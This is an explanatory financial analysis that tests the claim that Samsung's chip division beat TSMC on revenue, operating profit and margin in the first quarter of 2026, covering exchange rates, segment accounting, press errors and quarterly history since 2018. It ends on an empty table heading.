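# Samsung's chip division overtakes TSMC on revenue and profit in the 2026 memory shortage

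## Samsung, TSMC and the two kinds of chip business

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company behind Galaxy phones, is also the world's largest maker of memory chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest manufacturer of chips that other companies design. On 30 April 2026, Samsung reported that its chip division had taken in 81.7 trillion won from January to March and made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won (Samsung, 2026). At that week's exchange rate, the revenue was about $55 billion, compared with the $35.9 billion that TSMC (2026) reported for the same months. The division's operating profit and operating margin were also higher than TSMC's. The results led to the claim that Samsung's chip division had overtaken TSMC on all three measures for the first time since the end of 2018. The week after the results, Samsung became the second Asian company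 to pass $1 trillion in market value, after TSMC, according to Outlook Business' *Samsung Isn’t Just Consumer Tech, It’s Now Becoming a Chip Titan* (2026).

Revenue is the money customers pay for what a company sells. Operating profit is what remains after subtracting the costs of production, research, selling and administration, but not interest or tax. Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. A supermarket chain can have enormous revenue and a thin margin, and a small software firm the reverse. How decisive a lead on all three measures is depends on what the two companies sell, and they mostly sell different things.

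### What Samsung's chip division sells

Samsung runs its chip business as the Device Solutions (DS) division, which consists of Memory, System LSI and Foundry.

The Memory business makes DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is the fast working memory that a processor uses as it runs, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so solid-state drives use it to store files. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside an AI processor so that data can move between them very quickly. The newest generation, HBM4, began selling in 2026. All other DRAM, the kind in servers, PCs and phones, is called conventional DRAM, and in early 2026 it was more profitable than HBM.

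System LSI designs chips, mostly main processors and camera sensors for phones. Foundry manufactures chips to other people's designs, as TSMC does, and also makes the base die for HBM4, the logic chip at the bottom of the stack. Both are much smaller than Memory. *삼성전자, 1분기 반도체로만 54兆 벌었다* (박, 2026), in the Herald Business newspaper, estimated that Memory alone earned about 55 trillion won in the quarter. That is more than the whole division's profit, because the other two businesses together lost money. So in practice, comparing the DS division with TSMC means comparing a memory maker with a foundry.

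### Memory follows a market price

Conventional DRAM is close to a commodity. The industry standards body JEDEC specifies how each generation of DRAM must behave, so a PC maker can buy much the same part from Samsung, its South Korean rival SK hynix, the US company Micron or, increasingly, China's CXMT. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung held 38% of the world DRAM market, SK hynix 25%, Micron 24% and CXMT 10%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in *TSMC도 최대 실적·CXMT 글로벌 첫 10%… 미중 추격도 빨라졌다* (송, 2026).

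Buyers of such similar products choose largely on price and availability, and the price moves with supply and demand. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, usually each quarter, while smaller lots sell at a spot price that changes daily. Both prices can change a lot within a few months. The same 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older PC part, cost $13 on average in March 2026 and $26 in September, according to *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다* (권, 2026), published by the news site iNews24.

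A hypothetical example shows how that affects a company's accounts. A memory factory makes 100 chips a quarter and costs $700 a quarter to run, whatever the chips sell for. At $10 a chip, its revenue is $1,000, its operating profit is $300 and its margin is 30%. If the price rises 90% to $19 and nothing else changes, revenue rises to $1,900, profit quadruples to $1,200 and the margin rises to about 63%. If the price instead falls to $6, the factory loses $100.

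The example's 90% price rise is close to what happened. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relayed a Chosun Daily report that DRAM and NAND prices had jumped by nearly that much from one quarter to the next. The example shows only the direction of the effect, because real factories have some costs that vary with output and Samsung also changed its mix of products. But when costs are mostly fixed, one price rise lifts revenue, profit and margin together. A memory maker that pulls ahead on all three in the same quarter may well have done so just by selling into a rising market, in which case the three leads are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

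The same arithmetic applies in a downturn, as it did for Samsung in 2023. StorageNewsletter (2026) put the DS division's quarterly revenue at about 13 trillion won at the bottom of that year's memory slump, 25 trillion in the first quarter of 2025 and 81.7 trillion a year later.

### Foundry work follows an agreement

TSMC manufactures chips that its customers, such as Nvidia and Apple, design. It breaks down its sales by manufacturing process, which the industry labels in nanometers (a smaller number means a newer process that packs circuits more densely). In the first quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometer process brought in 25% of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, while 5-nanometer brought in 36% and 7-nanometer 13%.

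Apple can't use a processor that TSMC makes for Nvidia, so such chips have no general market price. The customer and the foundry agree on a price, and the customer can't easily switch foundries afterwards. Engineers have to adapt a design to each foundry's process, so changing or adding a manufacturer takes years. In June 2026 AMD, an American processor company, was in talks with Samsung about production starting in 2028, according to Kiến Văn (2026), in *Samsung đạt lợi nhuận kỷ lục mảng kinh doanh chip*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên.

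The last quarter of 2022, when demand for electronics had collapsed, shows how differently a downturn affects the two businesses. According to an early 2023 column from UNIST, a South Korean science and technology university, Samsung's chip division made a profit of 0.27 trillion won on revenue of about 20 trillion, while TSMC made 13.3 trillion on about 25.6 trillion. Those figures imply a margin of a little over 1% for Samsung and 52% for TSMC. In the first quarter of 2026, with memory prices soaring, Samsung's margin was 65.7% and TSMC's was 58.1%. From a very bad quarter for memory to a very good one, TSMC's margin rose by six points and Samsung's by more than sixty. Two quarters are a small sample, and these are close to the extremes, but it would be hard to conclude from them that TSMC's performance had worsened.

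HBM falls between the two kinds of chip business. It is memory, but its makers typically sell it under annual contracts that fix the price in advance, whereas they renegotiate most conventional DRAM every quarter. On its April earnings call, Samsung acknowledged for the first time that conventional DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, the product most closely tied to AI, and attributed this to the difference in contracts, according to 聯合新聞網's *三星單季獲利 賺贏去年* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Prices had risen sharply since HBM buyers locked in theirs. Samsung added that it would not cut HBM supply to chase the short-term profit, and that it expected the gap to narrow markedly by 2027.

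Samsung has also started selling ordinary memory in a way that looks more like foundry work. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Memory boom fuels Samsung's record quarter*, by July 2026 it had signed long-term supply agreements with five large data center customers, with a base term of five years and substantial advance payments; it expected such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its planned capacity. The contracts have not yet been tested by a downturn, but if they hold in one, memory revenue could become steadier than it was in 2022.

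As 송 noted, TSMC competes directly with Samsung in contract manufacturing (foundry) but not in memory, Samsung's main business. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung held 6.5% of the foundry market and TSMC held 72.3%, according to 서울신문's *TSMC 1분기 파운드리 점유율 70% 넘어…삼성전자와 격차 확대* (2026).

### Why memory ran short in 2026

The companies building AI data centers wanted more memory than the industry could make. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had all signaled, a day before Samsung's results, that they would keep spending heavily on AI. According to *삼성전자, 반도체로만 54조 벌어… AI發 초호황은 계속된다* (2026), a results-day report in the Seoul daily 세계일보, the industry's emphasis had also moved from training models to inference (running the finished models for users), which needs more memory chips.

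Memory makers had shifted more of their capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the advanced chips used with Nvidia's AI processors. That left less capacity for conventional DRAM, so the supply of ordinary chips for servers, PCs and phones tightened and their prices rose too. Higher prices helped Samsung's chip division but raised costs for its phone and network business, which has to buy memory. Cyprus Mail reported that the phone and network business's profit fell 35% from a year earlier, partly because of rising chip prices.

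Building more factories would add supply, but it takes years. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were already producing as much as they could in April, according to 세계일보, which said a new factory takes five years or more to complete. In July, Samsung gave a lower figure of more than three and a half years from the start of construction to the first wafers, and concluded that supply would not increase meaningfully before 2028. Any increase that year would have to come largely from plants already under way, since a factory begun in July 2026 would not produce anything until 2030 on Samsung's timetable.

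Samsung had an interest in predicting a long shortage, because it was negotiating multi-year contracts with worried customers and, by July, trying to calm investors who feared that the boom had peaked. Its forecast that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027 rested on orders already placed, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order early. New supply was also coming from CXMT, a Chinese company that concentrates on conventional DRAM. The company has been expanding production and raised its share of the world market from 4% to 10% in a year. The shortage of early 2026 is not in doubt, but these are reasons for some caution about how long it will last.

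### Where the three-measure claim came from

The Korean press has followed the contest between the two companies for years, usually with a caveat. In July 2024, when Samsung looked likely to regain the lead in revenue, 김 (2024) warned in *삼성전자 반도체 매출, 8분기 만에 TSMC 추월했나* that simple comparisons were difficult because Samsung makes memory and other chips while TSMC is purely a foundry. People in the industry nonetheless saw symbolic value in being first.

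The 2026 comparisons began before Samsung had published any figures for its chip division. On 7 April the company reported a preliminary operating profit of 57.2 trillion won for the whole group, including phones and televisions. Writing in the Korea Economic Daily, 강 and 조 (2026), in *실적은 엔비디아급…시총은 5분의 1*, compared this with TSMC's latest available profit, 26.6 trillion won for the previous quarter. They also noted that Samsung's profit was larger than TSMC's expected first-quarter revenue of 52 to 53 trillion won. The comparison covers a single measure, sets a whole electronics group against a chip manufacturer, and takes the two profits from different quarters.

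After Samsung released its divisional accounts on 30 April, attention moved to margins. 경향신문's *삼성전자, 1분기 영업익 94%가 반도체…모바일·가전은 부진* put the DS division's margin at 65.7%, ahead of Nvidia's 65.0% and TSMC's 58.1% but behind SK hynix's 71.5%. TrendForce published much the same comparison that day, crediting the Chosun Daily and ZDNet. SK hynix, Samsung's closest memory rival, also depends on memory, and whatever lifted Samsung's margin above TSMC's lifted SK hynix's further.

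The full version of the claim, with all three measures and the reference to 2018, has circulated in a Russian-language summary of another outlet's article. Nikkei Asia, a business publication that covered Samsung's chip profits in June, is a plausible source, but the evidence doesn't confirm it. Kiến Văn, which relayed Nikkei Asia's reporting partly through the technology site Gizmochina, described a record first-quarter chip profit and a queue of prospective foundry customers, but did not compare them with TSMC's revenue, profit or margin. It is therefore unclear who first combined the three measures or what method they used, including how they converted the currencies and which earlier quarters they checked, so the claim has to be judged against the two companies' accounts.

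## Putting the first-quarter 2026 accounts on the same basis

In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's chip division led TSMC by about $20 billion in revenue, $16 billion in operating profit and 7.6 percentage points of operating margin. These figures come from converting both companies' accounts at the quarter's average exchange rates. Other reports give different amounts, mostly because they used another exchange rate or counted a different part of Samsung.

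### Which part of Samsung to count

Samsung Electronics has four divisions. DS makes chips; Device eXperience (DX) sells phones, televisions and appliances; Samsung Display makes screens; and Harman makes car electronics and audio equipment. Samsung's *Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) put the DS division's revenue at 81.716 trillion won and its operating profit at 53.663 trillion, a margin of 65.7%.

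Samsung as a whole took in 133.9 trillion won (about $90 billion) and made an operating profit of 57.2 trillion won, a margin of 42.8%, well below TSMC's 58.1%. It therefore beat TSMC on revenue and profit but not on margin, and only its chip division beat TSMC on all three measures.

The accounts show no sign that Samsung keeps large costs outside its divisions, for example in a head office. If it kept some of the chip division's costs there, comparing the division with all of TSMC could be unfair. The four divisions' operating profits add up to 57.216 trillion won, and the company's total is 57.233 trillion. The remaining 0.017 trillion is a profit rather than a cost, and presumably comes from small businesses that Samsung doesn't list separately.

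Samsung doesn't explain in the notes how it splits shared costs between divisions, so a smaller distortion is possible. If Samsung had charged about 6 trillion won of chip costs to its other divisions, correcting that would lower the DS margin to TSMC's level. Erasing the lead in operating profit would take a correction of about 23 trillion won, and the other divisions had only 63 trillion won of revenue between them. Nothing in the accounts points to an error of either size, but the margin lead is clearly less secure than the profit lead.

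TSMC's chip business doesn't need to be separated out in this way, because the whole company makes chips. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives revenue of NT$1,134.10 billion (NT$ is the Taiwan dollar) and an operating profit of NT$658.97 billion. The figures cover the same three months as Samsung's, and each company follows its own country's version of the International Financial Reporting Standards. Companies sometimes differ in which minor items they count as operating income. TSMC includes NT$1.68 billion of such items, but leaving them out would lower its operating margin only from 58.1% to 58.0%.

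The comparison can't go beyond operating profit because Samsung doesn't break down interest, tax or net profit by division. It also doesn't report each division's assets and liabilities, because its management committee doesn't regularly receive those figures, so an outsider can't work out from these accounts whether the DS division or TSMC earned more on the money invested in it.

### Converting won and Taiwan dollars

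TSMC reported revenue of NT$1,134.10 billion, or US$35.90 billion. These figures match at the quarter's average exchange rate of NT$31.59 to the US dollar, so TSMC evidently converts at the average rate. That suits revenue and profit better than the rate on any one day, because both build up over three months. At the same rate, TSMC's operating profit comes to US$20.9 billion.

Samsung publishes its accounts in won, so it is fair to convert them to dollars at the average exchange rate for the same quarter. FRED's *Currency Conversions* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists that rate as 1,464.19 won to the dollar, averaged from daily rates that the OECD compiled.

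| First quarter of 2026 | Samsung DS division | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, own currency | 81.72 trillion won | NT$1,134.10 billion |
| Operating profit, own currency | 53.66 trillion won | NT$658.97 billion |
| Average rate to the US dollar | 1,464.19 won | NT$31.59 |
| Revenue, US dollars | $55.8 billion | $35.9 billion |
| Operating profit, US dollars | $36.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 65.7% | 58.1% |

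The DS division had about 1.55 times TSMC's revenue and 1.76 times its operating profit. The gaps are $19.9 billion and $15.8 billion.

The gaps published with the three-measure claim were slightly smaller, at $19.3 billion in revenue and $15.4 billion in operating profit. Converting at about 1,480 won to the dollar gives both figures. That rate is close to those implied by some news coverage of the results, though it wasn't the quarter's average. Notebookcheck, a technology site, put Samsung's total revenue at $90.4 billion, which implies 1,481 won to the dollar, and Cyprus Mail put the chip division's profit at $36.15 billion, which implies about 1,485. Whoever calculated the gaps probably used a rate from around the date of the results.

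Other outlets used exchange rates further from the average. TechMoran's *Samsung Posts Record Q1 2026 Profit of $41.8 Billion* converted the DS division's revenue to $59.7 billion and its profit to $39.2 billion, which implies about 1,369 won to the dollar. SamMobile (2026) used about 1,375 for the company's totals. The won hadn't been that strong on average in any quarter since the start of 2025 (the closest was 1,386, in the third quarter of 2025), so both sites may have used an out-of-date rate. Daily Tribune's *Samsung profit jumps eightfold, hits $89 billion* (2026) used two rates in one article, roughly 1,490 for the company and 1,510 for the chip division.

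| Rate used for the won | DS revenue | DS operating profit | Revenue lead over TSMC | Profit lead over TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,369 (TechMoran) | $59.7 billion | $39.2 billion | $23.8 billion | $18.3 billion |
| 1,464 (quarter's average) | $55.8 billion | $36.7 billion | $19.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 1,480 (fits the published gaps) | $55.2 billion | $36.3 billion | $19.3 billion | $15.4 billion |
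| About 1,510 (Daily Tribune) | $54.1 billion | $35.5 billion | $18.2 billion | $14.6 billion |

The revenue lead varies by more than $5 billion across the table, although Samsung's revenue in won is the same in every row. So a dollar gap quoted to the nearest hundred million is too precise unless the exchange rate is also given. The finding that Samsung led is much less sensitive to the exchange rate. The won would have had to average about 2,280 to the dollar for the DS division's revenue to match TSMC's, and about 2,570 for its operating profit to match.

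### Margins and the cost of factories

Margins need no currency conversion. Each company's profit and revenue are in the same currency, so any exchange rate applied to both cancels out when profit is divided by revenue. This makes the margin the easiest of the three measures to check.

Exchange rates can still change a company's margin. If a manufacturer is paid in US dollars but pays its staff in local currency, a stronger dollar raises its revenue by more than its costs. TSMC's gross margin (the margin before research, selling and administrative costs) rose from 62.3% to 66.2% in one quarter. The company cited a more favorable exchange rate, lower costs and fuller factories, but didn't say how much each contributed.

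Depreciation matters here because chip factories are so expensive. A company spreads the price of a machine over the years it expects to use it, and subtracts each year's share, called depreciation, from that year's profit. If two companies buy the same machine, the one that assumes a longer life for it reports a higher operating profit in the early years without having sold anything more.

In the first quarter, the DS division recorded 10.2 trillion won of depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for intangible assets such as patents), or 12.5% of its revenue. TSMC recorded NT$165.45 billion, or 14.6%. Adding these charges back to operating profit gives margins of 78.2% for the DS division and 72.7% for TSMC. This reduces Samsung's lead from 7.6 percentage points to 5.5, so its lower charge relative to revenue explains about two points of the lead. Some of that may reflect real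 differences, such as the age of the factories or the jump in memory prices, which made every cost smaller relative to revenue.

### Chips that Samsung sells to itself

The DS division sells some of its chips to Samsung's DX division, which makes phones. Suppose DS sells DX a memory chip for $50, and DX puts it in a phone that it sells for $800. The two divisions report a combined $850 in revenue, but only $800 came from outside Samsung. Accountants call the $50 an inter-segment sale, and Samsung has to subtract it when it calculates its total revenue.

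Samsung's divisional revenues add up to more than the company's total. DS had revenue of 81.7 trillion won, DX 52.7 trillion, Samsung Display 6.7 trillion and Harman 3.8 trillion, which together make 144.9 trillion. The company reported 133.9 trillion and lists the 11.0 trillion difference in a column headed "intercompany reconciliations".

TSMC's $35.9 billion includes no internal sales, because TSMC reports as a single consolidated company. One argument for counting the DS division's internal sales is that Samsung's phone business would otherwise have had to buy those chips from another memory maker. But excluding them gives a stricter and better test of whether one chip business has overtaken the other, because TSMC has to win all its revenue from outside customers, while some of the DS division's comes from a sister division.

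Samsung doesn't disclose how much of the 11.0 trillion won belongs to the DS division. Some of it is likely to be screens that Samsung Display sold to the phone business. Subtracting the entire amount from DS, the worst case, would still leave revenue of 70.7 trillion won ($48.3 billion at the quarter's average exchange rate), $12.4 billion more than TSMC's.

The 11.0 trillion won may slightly understate internal sales. The listed figures add up exactly to the company's revenue, so any sales by Samsung's small businesses outside the four divisions must already be netted off in that amount. The understatement would have to be enormous to matter here, because the DS division led TSMC by about 29 trillion won in revenue, more than two and a half times the 11.0 trillion.

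Internal sales can move operating profit between divisions, but they don't inflate the company's total, because one division's income is another's cost. In the phone example, if the DS division raised its price from $50 to $60, $10 of profit would move from DX to DS. The reconciliation column grew from 7.0 trillion won to 11.0 trillion in a year, while the revenue of DX and Samsung Display grew only modestly. A likely reason is that the phone business was paying much more for its memory.

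If the DS division had made all 11.0 trillion won of internal sales and given those chips away, its costs would be the same, but its revenue and operating profit would each be 11.0 trillion won lower. It would have 42.6 trillion won ($29.1 billion) of profit on 70.7 trillion won of revenue, a margin of 60.3%. It would still lead TSMC on all three measures, although by only about two percentage points on margin. No realistic correction would be that severe, so inter-segment sales can't account for Samsung's lead.

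Internal sales affect a common statistic, the DS division's share of Samsung's revenue. The division's revenue was 61% of the company's total but 56% of the divisions' combined revenue. The 61% figure compares divisional revenue, which includes internal sales, with a company total that excludes them.

### Why the profit rose 49-fold in one report and 54-fold in another

The DS division's operating profit rose from 1.1055 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025 to 53.6633 trillion won a year later, 48.5 times as much.

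News reports mostly used rounded numbers. Cyprus Mail described a 49-fold jump from 1.1 trillion won to 53.7 trillion, a ratio of 48.8. Saleem, in *Samsung Q1 2026 Earnings*, called it a 48x surge. The 54-fold figure appears to come from rounding the 2025 profit down to 1 trillion won, as PhoneArena did, which gives a ratio of 53.7. The 49-fold figure is better to use than the 54-fold one.

Rounding matters this much only because the DS division's profit in the first quarter of 2025 was so small, at 1.1 trillion won, a margin of 4.4%. If it had been 2.2 trillion won, the same 2026 profit would have given a multiple of about 24. TSMC's operating profit rose 62% over the year, from a quarter in which its margin was already 48.5%. A company that profitable can't increase its profit 49-fold in a year by any normal means, so the multiples are a poor way to compare the two businesses. The DS division's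 profit rose by 52.6 trillion won, a figure that rounding barely changes.

### The margin above 70%

A report on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, put the margin in Samsung's chip division above 70% in the first quarter and credited the figure to Counterpoint. Samsung's own accounts give 65.7%. Most likely, Counterpoint's figure covers only memory, and the description changed as others repeated it.

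In April, three weeks before Samsung published its divisional accounts, Counterpoint Research's *Samsung Hits Record Profit as Memory Revenue Soars to $50.4 Billion* (2026) estimated Samsung's memory revenue using the firm's Memory Tracker, which covers DRAM and NAND. The firm also discusses soaring operating margins in *Memory Tracker and Forecast Insights Report Q1 2026* (Hwang, 2026).

Samsung's accounts support this reading. Memory revenue was 74.8 trillion won. Since System LSI and Foundry lost money, Memory's profit was higher than the division's total profit of 53.7 trillion won, so its margin was above 71.8%. Herald Business estimates Memory's profit at about 55 trillion won, which would make the margin about 74%.

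So both figures can be right. The 65.7% figure is the better match for TSMC's 58.1% when testing the claim about the chip division, because it includes the losses in chip design and contract manufacturing.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Some reports gave Samsung Electronics' totals as the chip division's. Gulf Daily News, a newspaper in Bahrain, wrote that the semiconductor division had record revenue of 133.9 trillion won and an operating profit of 57.2 trillion, more than eight times its profit a year earlier. All three figures are for the whole company. The error is easy to miss in the profit, because the chip division earned 94% of the company's total. But using the company's revenue makes the division's revenue look two and a half times TSMC's, and makes its margin look 15 points lower than TSMC's when it was actually higher.

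The Daily Tribune's headline gives Samsung's profit as $89 billion, which was its revenue. The article correctly gives the operating profit as $38.36 billion. PhoneArena made a smaller error by attributing the whole division's profit to the memory business, which slightly understates what memory earned.

Other reports mixed up the periods. Notebookcheck described the 69% rise in Samsung's revenue as a change from the previous quarter, but it was the change from a year earlier. Samsung reported a 43% rise from the previous quarter. TrendForce's *Samsung’s DS Division Tops NVIDIA With 65.7% Operating Margin* (2026) relayed a Chosun Daily report that the chip division's sales had nearly doubled in a year and its profit had more than tripled. But sales had more than tripled over the year, and profit had risen 48.5-fold. The near-doubling fits the 86% increase in sales that Samsung reported from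 the previous quarter.

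## Checking the claim "first time since late 2018"

The claim is correct only if it means that Samsung's chip business led TSMC in revenue, operating profit and margin at the same time. It had higher revenue than TSMC until the middle of 2022 and higher operating profit for part of 2021, but its margin was below TSMC's from the start of 2019 until 2026.

The claim holds only if Samsung led on all three measures in the last quarter of 2018 and TSMC led on at least one of them in each of the next 28 quarters, through the end of 2025.

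### Six quarters side by side

All amounts below are in trillions of won, which leaves Samsung's own figures as it published them.

| Quarter | Revenue, Samsung chips | Revenue, TSMC | Operating profit, Samsung chips | Operating profit, TSMC | Margin, Samsung chips | Margin, TSMC | Samsung ahead on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2018 | 18.75 | 10.5 | 7.77 | 3.9 | 41.4% | 37.0% | All three |
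| Q1 2019 | 14.47 | 8.0 | 4.12 | 2.3 | 28.5% | 29.4% | Revenue, profit |
| Q3 2021 | 26.41 | 17.2 | 10.06 | 7.1 | 38.1% | 41.2% | Revenue, profit |
| Q4 2022 | 20.07 | 25.6 | 0.27 | 13.3 | 1.3% | 52% | None |
| Q4 2025 | about 44 | about 49 | 16 to 17 (estimate) | about 26 | 36% to 39% | 54% | None |
| Q1 2026 | 81.7 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 30.5 | 65.7% | 58.1% | All three |

Samsung's older releases call the DS division's three businesses the "semiconductor business" and, like the 2026 accounts, include inter-segment sales in its revenue.

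Converting TSMC's results into won requires an exchange rate for each quarter, which companies that publish their results in both currencies provide. The rate was about 1,114 won to the dollar in LEDinside's *Samsung Reports Profit Growth in 2018 and Targets Premium Products for 2019* (2019), 1,124 in LG Electronics' *LG Announces First-Quarter 2019 Financial Results* (2019) and 1,158 in LG Electronics' *LG Announces Third-Quarter 2021 Financial Results* (2021). The conversions for the last quarter of 2022 are UNIST's. The exchange rates don't affect which company led. The revenue lead most sensitive to them is the one in the last quarter of 2025, and the won would have had to average about 1,300 to the dollar, instead of roughly 1,450, to eliminate it.

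The row for the last quarter of 2025 is the least exact. Samsung's revenue is calculated from the 86% rise it reported for the next quarter, and TSMC's from the 6.3% rise that SemiMedia reported. Samsung's chip profit is an analysts' estimate, which TrendForce's *Samsung's Q4 Profit Soars 208% to Record 20 Trillion Won* (2026) reported three weeks before the divisional accounts came out. A sizeable error in the estimate would not change the result. Samsung as a whole made 20.07 trillion won that quarter, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Trails SK hynix for 2025 but Tops Q4* (2026). If the chip division had earned all of that, its margin would have been 46%, still well short of TSMC's.

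### The end of the 2017–18 boom

Samsung's chip division last led TSMC on both revenue and profit as a memory boom was ending. In the second quarter of 2017, the boom had lifted Samsung's chip sales past those of Intel, the industry's leader since 1993. According to Jeong's *Samsung, the Absolute Memory Leader, Rises to Semiconductor Throne Riding the Supercycle*, Samsung stayed ahead of Intel for six quarters. The boom peaked in the third quarter of 2018, when the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $8.19 and memory made up about 85% of Samsung's chip sales.

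In 2018, Samsung's chip business earned 44.57 trillion won on revenue of 86.29 trillion, a margin of 52%. TSMC's operating profit for the year was 15.3 trillion won, about a third as much, according to Woo in *Performance Gap Widens... Intel and TSMC Accelerate While Samsung Falls Behind*.

By the fourth quarter, data center companies were using up the chips they had in stock instead of buying more. Samsung (2019) reported a chip profit of 7.77 trillion won on revenue of 18.75 trillion, a margin of 41.4%. The annual totals imply an average margin of about 54% over the first nine months. For the same quarter, TSMC (2019) reported revenue of $9.40 billion and a margin of 37.0%. Samsung still had nearly twice TSMC's revenue and profit, but its lead in margin had shrunk to 4.4 percentage points.

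### Margin was the first lead to go

One quarter later, Samsung had lost its margin lead. Samsung (2019) reported that its chip profit had fallen to 4.12 trillion won, a margin of 28.5%. TSMC (2019) reported that its revenue had fallen 24.5% from the previous quarter, partly because a batch of defective photoresist (the light-sensitive chemical used in printing circuits) cost it about 3.5% of revenue. But TSMC's margin fell by less than eight percentage points, to 29.4%, compared with a thirteen-point drop at Samsung.

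Samsung's revenue was 1.8 times TSMC's, so it still made far more profit at a slightly lower margin.

Another 0.13 trillion won of profit would have closed the small gap of 0.9 points, and the companies' different depreciation charges made a difference of about two points in 2026. With slightly different accounting, Samsung might also have led on all three measures in the first quarter of 2019, which would move the date in the claim one quarter later, to early 2019.

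There is no such doubt about the rest of 2019. Falling memory prices cut Samsung's chip revenue that year by 25%, to 64.94 trillion won, and its chip profit by 69%, to 14 trillion won, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics' Operating Profit Hits Lowest in 4 Years*. Excluding the first quarter, these figures give a margin of about 20%, while TSMC had forecast 31% to 33% for the second quarter. The two companies' annual profits were about equal in 2019. In 2020, TSMC's profit was higher, although Samsung still had more revenue.

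### The near miss of 2021

Samsung started 2021 badly, partly because its factory in Austin, Texas, had to shut down for a time. Its chip margin in the first quarter was 17.7% against TSMC's 41.5%, according to Woo and Jeong's *TSMC Sets New Sales Record for 4 Consecutive Quarters*. Memory prices then recovered. The price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose about 27% in the second quarter, though at $4.10 the chip still cost half what it had in 2018.

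That was enough to put Samsung back in front on profit. Woo and Jeong reported in *Samsung Electronics Rides Semiconductor Supercycle* that Samsung's chip business made nearly 7 trillion won in the second quarter. TSMC (2021) reported a profit of NT$145.7 billion, or about 6 trillion won. In the third quarter, Samsung (2021) reported a chip profit of 10.06 trillion won, and its lead grew to about 3 trillion won.

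The third quarter of 2021 is also when Samsung came closest to leading on all three measures again. Its margin was 38.1%, while TSMC (2021) reported 41.2%. If Samsung's chip costs had been about 0.8 trillion won lower, it would have led on all three, and the correct claim in 2026 would have been "first time since 2021". Samsung also benefited that quarter from stronger foreign currencies, mainly the dollar, which it said added about 0.8 trillion won to the whole company's profit compared with the quarter before.

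TSMC had also become harder to beat. Samsung's 38.1% would have been enough to pass TSMC's margin of 37.0% in late 2018. But TSMC (2022) reported a margin of 49.1% for the second quarter of 2022, and by the end of 2025 its margin was 54%. To pass TSMC again, Samsung needed a memory recovery that lifted its margin well above its late 2018 level.

### The slump of 2022–23 and the close call of 2024

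Samsung lost its last remaining lead over TSMC, in revenue, in the third quarter of 2022, when the memory market turned down again. It then trailed TSMC for seven quarters in a row, according to Asia Economy's *Did Samsung Electronics Semiconductor Sales Surpass TSMC After 8 Quarters?*.

The fall in profit was much steeper. In the last quarter of 2022, Samsung's chip profit was about a fiftieth of TSMC's and its lowest since the second quarter of 2009. The chip division then lost money in every quarter of 2023. *Samsung joins Nvidia in AI semiconductor boom* (Lee, 2024) reports a loss of 14.9 trillion won for the year, slightly more than the business had earned in all of 2019. The whole memory industry was in a slump because manufacturers had built up too much stock and prices had collapsed.

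The division returned to profit in the first quarter of 2024, with 1.91 trillion won on revenue of 23.14 trillion, a margin of 8%.

Samsung may have briefly regained the revenue lead in the second quarter of 2024. TSMC's revenue of NT$673.51 billion was worth about 28.5 trillion won. Before Samsung published its divisional figures, securities firms forecast its chip revenue at between 27 trillion won (BNK Investment & Securities) and 28.8 trillion won (Hanwha Investment & Securities). These figures are so close that an exchange rate change of about 1% could determine which company was ahead. It would therefore be risky to write that Samsung's revenue lead in 2026 was its first since 2022.

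That quarter is unlikely to contradict the claim about all three measures. Samsung's total operating profit, including phones and screens, was 10.4 trillion won. Even if chips had earned all of it, the chip division's operating margin would have been under 39%. TSMC's was 52% at the end of 2022 and 48.5% at the start of 2025, and it is unlikely to have fallen below 39% in between.

### From last to first in one quarter

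The DS division's recovery began slowly in 2025, with a margin of 4.4% in the first quarter. For the third quarter, Samsung (2025) reported a profit of 7.0 trillion won on revenue of 33.1 trillion, a margin of 21%. Samsung called that quarter's memory revenue a record, but the division's margin was still less than half of TSMC's.

Memory prices then rose by more than 50% in the fourth quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q4 2025 Samsung Reclaims Top Memory Spot With $26 Bn in Revenue* (2026), and the firm expected them to rise by another 50% in the first quarter of 2026. The DS division's margin rose from 21% to between 36% and 39%, and then to 65.7%.

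In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's chip division was still behind TSMC on revenue, profit and margin. It regained the lead on all three in the next quarter, not one at a time over several years, as the phrase "first time since 2018" may suggest.

### SK hynix passed TSMC's margin first

SK hynix overtook TSMC on margin a quarter before Samsung did in this boom. In the last three months of 2025, it made an operating profit of 19.17 trillion won on revenue of 32.83 trillion, a margin of 58%. TSMC's margin was 54%, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix posts record 2025 profit on AI memory boom* (2026).

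SK hynix passed TSMC only on that measure. Its revenue was about two-thirds of TSMC's, and its profit was a little under three-quarters. But it probably made more profit than Samsung's entire chip division, with three-quarters of the revenue.

SK hynix's revenue had risen 34% from the previous quarter and its operating profit 68%, according to Digital Today. The company credited demand for both HBM and ordinary server memory. Revenue had grown by about 8.3 trillion won and operating profit by about 7.8 trillion, so more than 90% of the added revenue became profit. Margins across the memory business were therefore rising fast, and Samsung's passed TSMC's one quarter after SK hynix's did.

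### Counting 29 quarters

Samsung last led on all three measures in the fourth quarter of 2018. It then went 28 quarters without such a lead, from the first quarter of 2019 through the fourth quarter of 2025, so the first quarter of 2026 was its first such lead in 29 quarters. Asia Economy counted the same way in 2024, when Samsung had trailed on revenue for seven quarters and regaining the lead in the next one would have been a first in eight.

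TSMC didn't need to win the same measure every time for the claim to hold. Any one of the three was enough.

| Period | Quarters | Why Samsung did not lead on all three |
|---|---|---|
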